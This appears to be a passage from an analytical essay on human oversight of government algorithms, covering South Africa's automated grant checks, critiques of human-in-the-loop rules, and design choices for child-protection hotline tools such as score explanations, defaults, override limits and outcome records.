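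None of these laws requires an agency to show that its officials know useful facts that the data lack. *Tameside* concerns what the authority as a whole found out, and a court considers that question only if someone brings a claim. The agency could test its officials by comparing their decisions on cases with identical records, as researchers did with the bleeding patients, but it has no clear legal duty to do so.

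### The South African grant case

In South Africa, a court objected to a system that gave applicants little chance to supply missing information. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government launched in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, now pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month. Regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the computer's decision final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

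One check counted any bank deposit as a sign of income, although the money might have been a loan or belonged to someone else. An official could have asked about the deposit. Rejected applicants could appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though this figure does not show how many of those excluded were eligible.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the process. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late August 2026.

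Gaffley doesn't think automated decisions are inherently unlawful. The case depended on whether people could get the assistance the constitution promises them. Under that approach, a human signature would not make a process lawful if it still treated every deposit as income.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Canada's rules, for example, require a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. A benefits officer's signature would formally satisfy this requirement.

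Green's main objection is that people often can't do what these policies expect of them. London police officers judged matches from a facial-recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when the output is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. A right to request human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can pursue it, and by then the harm may already have happened.

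The evidence for Green's view is mixed. In the bail study, an estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, which supports Green. But staff in Allegheny County often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low, as Green acknowledges, and in Colorado children fared better when teams had a score they were free to ignore. The Colorado result shows that a score can help people decide, but it is harder to show that people can catch a score's mistakes.

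Green also argues that a promise of human oversight leads people to accept flawed tools. If officials often need to override a tool because nobody trusts its predictions, the agency should improve it or stop using it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, provided that they kept their discretion. Despite its doubts about the score, the court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green finds this circular, since a score that may not change any sentence is pointless. This criticism is a little harsh, because a score that made no difference to one sentence could still affect others. However, the court did leave judges to deal with a score whose accuracy it was unsure of.

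Oversight rules can also direct blame toward junior staff. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Examples like this show that officials can become scapegoats, but they don't show how often agencies adopt bad tools because an oversight rule reassured them.

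### Justifying the arrangement beforehand

Green would require agencies to justify in writing, before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, both the algorithm and the role they propose for people. Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the starting point would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open, rigorous tests.

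| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit |

To combine human judgment with an algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and decide better with it. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because this is quick and cheap, and then the officials who would use the tool. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after adoption. It would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval before city departments can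 use surveillance technology.

This would expose the problem with the benefits officer, because the agency would need evidence that someone with 2 minutes and 24 seconds per case can find the mistakes. But the experiments could underestimate what officials contribute. A participant reading a written case in a laboratory can't telephone the claimant or notice what a caller leaves out, so the test would remove most of the private information that is supposed to justify discretion. A randomised pilot in a working office would be a fairer test, but the one in Colorado took 17 months and relied on hospital records that many agencies could not get.

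### Replies to Green

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, goes further than Green and opposes human oversight itself. Himmelreich argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow an AI's advice least when it would help them most, and proposes that decision-makers who recognise this weakness commit in advance to deferring to the AI. An English official with a discretionary power could not lawfully do this unless Parliament first changed the power, because the commitment would fetter the official's discretion. The argument also applies better when the official and the AI have the same information than when the official has heard something the AI has not.

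Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that human oversight is an unreliable safeguard but thinks the AI Act and research such as Green's focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. Banks argues that expertise, including the ability to oversee an AI system, develops through dealings with colleagues, the people who build the system and the people affected by decisions. Officials who see a confident score may be less likely to ask a colleague's opinion, and those who seldom hear criticism may come to tolerate it less. Banks also wants professionals to work with developers on choosing data and monitoring models, since reviewers at the end of the process have repeatedly failed to prevent bias.

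This would explain why the benefits officer fails. Someone who signs 200 recommendations alone has no time to compare notes with a colleague, tell a developer about a recurring error or hear from a claimant. It also fits the South African case, where applicants could not tell anyone what a deposit was for. But Banks offers a theory and does not measure whether closer relationships lead to fewer mistakes. In Colorado, larger teams did not clearly do better than smaller ones. Lipsky described Boston housing staff who were close to their traditional clients and used what they knew to help those clients, to the disadvantage of other applicants.

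## Design choices that divide the work between tool and official

The law lets an agency decide most of the details of a human-in-the-loop arrangement, including what officials learn about a score, when they see it and how much effort it takes to disagree with it. Choices that help officials use what they know usually require the agency to sacrifice something else it wants, such as speed or consistency.

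### What to tell officials about a score

*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports that the county gave its screeners three hours of training before it introduced its tool. Trainers explained that the score summarised a family's history and did not reflect the new allegation. But the department acknowledged in a 2024 research summary that screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed did not know which data the score used or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it behaved.

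One remedy is to show the reasons for each score, such as "four reports in the past year". Reasons help an official spot a wrong entry or notice that the score already reflects a fact. But an explanation can also make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the recommendation took less effort than doing the task unaided. A screener can quickly check the number of past reports, but not the combined effect of more than a hundred weighted features.

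Requiring explainable scores may also rule out a more accurate model. In 2017 Allegheny's developers tried a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. When each model flagged the riskiest quarter of cases, the random forest flagged 77 percent of the children later placed in foster care, compared with 58 percent for the existing model. But the developers could not clearly explain why the random forest scored one person above another. They suggested using it only for a high-risk flag and keeping the simpler model for the scores.

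Another remedy is to give officials a list of the information the model lacks. The list is short and the same for every case, and it directs officials to the private information that justifies their discretion. However, it might lead them to dismiss the score altogether.

### Reminding people what the model lacks

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested such a list on 664 people who predicted the sale prices of 24 houses. For each house, participants saw eight facts and the price predicted by a model that had been given only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the quality of the materials and finish, and the type of heating, which lowered its accuracy from 81 to 70 percent. The researchers chose houses so that the missing facts would have raised the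 model's prediction for half the houses and lowered it for the rest, which meant nobody could succeed just by guessing higher than the model.

The first 12 houses were for practice, and participants learned the true price after each guess, but they got no feedback on the other 12. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group was never told which facts the model lacked. Another saw a list of those facts once, before practice. The third saw the same list and also had the missing facts highlighted on every house.

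The constant reminders changed how participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale made their predictions. Without the reminders, many of them seem to have largely disregarded the model, and one person explained that its predictions didn't help because they were missing information. With the reminders, they more often started from the model's price and adjusted it for the missing facts.

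However, accuracy did not clearly improve. On average, people's predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by $17,466 in the group without reminders, $15,560 in the group that saw the list once and $20,226 in the group with constant reminders. Neither reminder group differed significantly from the group without reminders. But among inexperienced people, those who saw the list once made larger errors than those who never saw it. Holstein and colleagues suggest that seeing it once made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct it.

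The type of heating predicts a house's price well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point because other facts already carried most of the same information. Reminding people of such a fact could lead them to count it twice. Participants did not do so, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, which made it easy to learn that heating mattered little.

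These participants had only eight facts to read and learned from immediate feedback which ones mattered. Hotline screeners have hundreds of items and seldom learn the outcome, so reminders might help them more, but mistaken adjustments could also go uncorrected for longer. The experiment supports showing a specific reminder with every score, such as "this score does not include today's allegation", rather than giving a general warning during training, but it does not show that either would improve decisions at a hotline. Holstein and colleagues also warn that reminders could worsen bias if they encourage people to rely on judgments they make poorly, such as a doctor's judgment of how a patient from another culture is feeling.

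### Highlighting a few facts about each case

A tool could show the official a few important facts from the record instead of a score. The official could then check those facts and combine them with private information. Guo and Spiess simulated this with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. An algorithm selected facts for a simulated decision-maker, which used them to estimate each home's value and other characteristics without considering why they had been selected. The algorithm added one fact at a time, always choosing the one that brought the estimates closest to the truth.

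| Facts shown | Error (1 = no facts shown) |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home | 0.39 |
| Ten chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 |

When the algorithm could stop as soon as another fact would do harm, it showed a median of 25 facts, and the error fell to 0.13.

A true fact can do harm by changing what people assume about facts they have not seen. Suppose a third of families have only a drug problem, a third have only a housing problem and a third have neither. An official who knows only these proportions is assessing a family that has neither problem, and puts the chance of each at one third. If the tool shows only that the family has no drug problem, the official raises the chance of a housing problem to one half. The total squared error of the two estimates rises from 0.22 to 0.25.

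The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit, because the algorithm selected facts using each home's actual value, which the decision-maker was trying to estimate. It could leave out true facts that suggested the wrong price. A hotline tool would have to select facts using its own prediction of whether a child will come to harm, because the outcome isn't yet known. If that prediction were wrong, the selected facts could make it look convincing. In practice, ten selected facts might therefore be no better than the full file, and their advantage over a fixed list could shrink.

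The best selection of facts also depends on how officials interpret it. Someone who knows the selection rule can learn from what the tool leaves out, but a selection designed for that person can badly mislead someone who takes the facts at face value. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for people who take the facts at face value, partly because the best selection for people who know the rule is generally too hard to compute.

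### When to show the score

If officials record a judgment before they see the score, the score cannot influence that judgment. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that an early study by Chouldechova and colleagues found that screeners' decisions followed their own earlier ratings of risk and safety more closely than they followed the score. The screeners may have had better information than the tool, or they may have been unwilling to change their minds.

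Cognitive forcing measures interrupt automatic acceptance of advice, for example by delaying it or making people commit to an answer first. *AI Watchdog* reports that these measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three such measures failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that stricter versions tend to improve decisions but are less pleasant to use. Users also consider these systems less useful, according to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which matters in an office where staff may ignore the tool.

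Showing the score late has another drawback if the score mainly helps people interpret the allegation, as Grimon and Mills suspect it did in Colorado. An agency could get most of the advantages of showing it early and of showing it late by asking for a brief first judgment, then showing the score before the full discussion.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, define what a system should achieve when the person goes first. The person proposes a set of plausible answers *H*, and the system returns a revised set *C*. If *Y* is the true answer, the requirements are

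$$P(Y \notin C \mid Y \in H) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \in C \mid Y \notin H) \ge 1-\delta$$

Whoever sets up the system chooses two parameters, ε and δ. The first limits how often the system drops a correct answer that the person had proposed, and the second sets how often it must supply a correct answer that the person missed. In an experiment with picture puzzles, tightening or loosening these parameters changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. The system adjusts itself after each case, once the true answer is known, but at a hotline the true answer might not be known for two years, or ever.

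### How hard it should be to disagree

Allegheny's first default, in 2016, was called a "mandatory" screen-in, although supervisors could override it and the county documented and reviewed their overrides. The county set the threshold to flag as many families with a critical incident as possible, such as a child's death or near-death from abuse. The flag covered 24 percent of all reports and 49 percent of the 123 linked to such an incident. But some of these incidents came before the report or at the same time, and only 18 came more than 50 days later. The figures therefore show that the flag identified dangerous families, but not that it would have prevented half the incidents.

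By April 2024, the default was to investigate if the score was 18 to 20 and the household included a child under 16, and to screen out if the score was 1 to 12 and every child was at least 7. In both cases, staff saw the name of the protocol instead of the score. This discourages them from arguing over small differences in the score, but it also hides large differences in risk, because the chance of removal rises steeply among the highest scores.

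A default makes someone look again at a case that the office might otherwise dismiss. Before Allegheny introduced the tool, its staff screened out a quarter of the reports the tool would have flagged. But defaults also discourage justified overrides. Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors still screened out 21 percent of the children with a mandatory flag.

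The default to screen out reports scored as low-risk needs to be easier to override than the default to investigate those scored as high-risk. An official who wrongly screens out a report may leave a child in danger because of a score that does not include the allegation, while the opposite mistake sends an investigator on a needless visit.

An agency could also have the tool narrow the options and let the official choose from those that remain. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. The system rated each possible move and removed those that fell too far below the best one. The researchers found the best cut-off by testing different values on players. People who used the system did about 30 percent better than those who played alone and over 2 percent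 better than the AI alone.

The players did not have to recognise when the AI was wrong, which people often do badly. But they could not choose a move that the system had removed, even if they had a good reason. This design suits a game with many moves and a clear score better than a hotline, where there are few options and one unrecorded fact can make the lowest-rated option the right one.

### Which cases the tool should leave to people

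*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that in its first months, Allegheny's tool gave no score if the database had no earlier information about the children. The county regarded this as a problem and had fixed it by December 2016. One argument for withholding the score is that a low score for an unknown family mostly reflects missing data. But a screener without a score has nothing to compare with a first impression, and might take the lack of a score as reassurance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) predicts that withholding advice will ease the burden on people who consider themselves experts, but not on novices, who must still make the decision and also interpret the lack of advice.

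A model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases to leave alone, since it can be high in novel cases. The agency could instead ask whether anything an official might learn could change the decision. Suppose the agency investigates when the risk of harm is at least 20 percent, and the strongest facts that officials learn multiply or divide the odds of harm by six. Such a fact can change the decision only if the predicted risk is between about 4 and 60 percent. If the strongest facts change the odds by a factor of 30, the range widens to between about 1 and 88 percent.

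At a child-protection hotline, a nurse may report an infant's unexplained fracture, so nearly every case falls in the range that an official should decide. An agency whose officials learn only minor facts could safely automate many more decisions.

### Written reasons and limits on overrides

Written reasons make an override easier to review, but having to explain a judgment can make the judgment worse. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which people who tried to write down their criteria shifted to criteria that were easier to express but less reliable. A screener might omit a worrying detail of a call because it would look weak on a form. Screeners may also agree with the tool to avoid writing a reason, so the agency could ask for a one-line reason in a random sample of agreements too.

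A cap on overrides protects consistency more strictly, but it does not adjust to the number of overrides that are justified in a given week. If Allegheny had capped overrides at 10 percent of flagged children, supervisors would have had to investigate just over half of the flagged children they screened out. This would have been an improvement only if those children needed a visit. When the override rate is high, it is better to review a sample of the decisions than to forbid further overrides, because the score may be wrong.

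### How many people decide, and how long they have

Allegheny's supervisors, who make the final decision, can first correct the caseworker's report or send someone to gather missing information. In Colorado, a team discussed each report. Involving more people makes the outcome depend less on one official's preferences. But team members may defer to the most senior colleague, so an agency that wants independent opinions should have members write down their judgments before the discussion.

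Adding people or steps takes staff time. Allegheny's hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day, and screeners spend 25 to 35 minutes on each call and its report. Adding another person for ten minutes per decision would take over 13 hours of staff time a day. If 24 percent of reports were flagged as high-risk, adding that person only for those reports would take a little over three hours. Having caseworkers spend one minute per decision recording a first judgment would take 80 minutes a day.

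A tool can free up some of this time. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated that a tool in Colorado reduced processing time by about 5 percent, or a minute and a half on a half-hour call. If an agency instead uses the saved time to give each official more cases, it may lose the judgment it employs them for. Schechtman and colleagues cite research by Snyder and colleagues, who found that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly.

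### Experience and staff turnover

Human-services agencies adopt algorithms partly because of heavy workloads and high staff turnover, according to Saxena's *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2023). The agencies that most want a tool may therefore have the fewest experienced staff to notice its mistakes.

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 76 Allegheny screeners between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven senior screeners had worked extensively before the tool arrived, 16 junior screeners had started afterwards, and 49 temporary workers handled a quarter of the reports. Senior screeners were more likely than the others to recommend an investigation at the same score, even after the researchers allowed for the type of allegation and other recorded details. Junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely.

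A family's chance of an investigation therefore depended partly on who took the call, an inconsistency the tool was supposed to reduce. But senior screeners may have noticed dangers that junior ones missed, or they may simply have been more cautious. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of harm to children, so they could not tell which group decided better. Until an agency knows, making senior staff decide like junior staff could make decisions more consistent but lose the benefit of useful experience.

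Staff who have always had a score may never learn to assess a family without one. However, the researchers found no sign that junior screeners were worse at compensating for the software fault that displayed wrong scores. These junior screeners worked alongside senior colleagues, though, and may have learned from them how to check a file. To preserve this skill as senior colleagues leave, an agency could hide the score on a random sample of reports until the screener has made a full assessment.

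### Records that show whether overrides help

To learn whether its officials' overrides help, an agency needs several records for every case, including cases where the official agreed with the score.

| Record | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Score displayed | To know what the official departed from, even if the score was wrong and someone later corrected it |
| First judgment | To tell whether the score changed the official's mind |
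| Final decision | To identify overrides |
| Fact relied on | To check whether the score already reflected it, and whether it predicts harm |
| Later outcome | To find out whether the decision was right |

Allegheny already keeps a record of every run of its tool, including more than 800 variables for each person. Its screeners enter their ratings before they see the score.

Suppose officials' first judgments are right in 80 of 100 cases. After seeing the score, they abandon 4 correct judgments and fix 8 wrong ones, so 84 final decisions are right. An agency that recorded only the final decisions would know that 84 were right, but not whether the score had helped or how often it had misled officials.

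The outcome data must include families that the agency screened out, because the records of investigated children alone can't show whether supervisors screened out the safer children. Suppose supervisors receive 200 reports with high scores, investigate 150 and screen out 50. Serious harm later comes to 60 of the 150 investigated children (40 percent). If harm also comes to 5 of the 50 children screened out (10 percent), the supervisors seem to have screened out safer children. If it comes to 30 of the 50 (60 percent), they screened out the children in more danger.

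The choice of outcome also affects which children look safer. Of the children reported in Allegheny between 2010 and 2014, 13 percent of those screened in and 5 percent of those screened out entered foster care within two years. But 53 percent of the screened-out children were reported again, compared with 45 percent of those screened in. The screening decision can affect both outcomes, so neither comparison is fair, and the agency needs an outside measure such as hospital records.

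Even with hospital records, the 40 percent figure for investigated children could understate the danger they were in, because a visit may have prevented some harm. The agency could get a cleaner comparison by randomly choosing which borderline reports to investigate, as long as it kept any child in evident danger out of the randomization. It should also hide the scores from staff who handle a case later, as Allegheny does, so that the scores cannot influence their decisions and, through them, the outcome.

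### Monitoring officials without discouraging judgment

An agency can use records of overrides to learn from them, but also to blame individuals. Allegheny County plans to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken their decisions. This could help screeners, who otherwise seldom learn what happened to a family. But if managers look into an override only after a child is hurt, screeners will learn to follow high scores and override low ones, whatever they know about the family.

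It also takes many cases to judge an individual's skill at overriding the tool. Someone who tossed a coin would be right in at least 12 of 20 cases about a quarter of the time, so 12 good overrides out of 20 are weak evidence of skill. An agency can learn sooner by pooling overrides that rest on the same kind of fact, such as a violent partner's return, and telling everyone how often that fact justified a visit. It would still need to check individual records for signs of prejudice, such as a supervisor screening out high-scoring white families much more readily than Black families with similar allegations.
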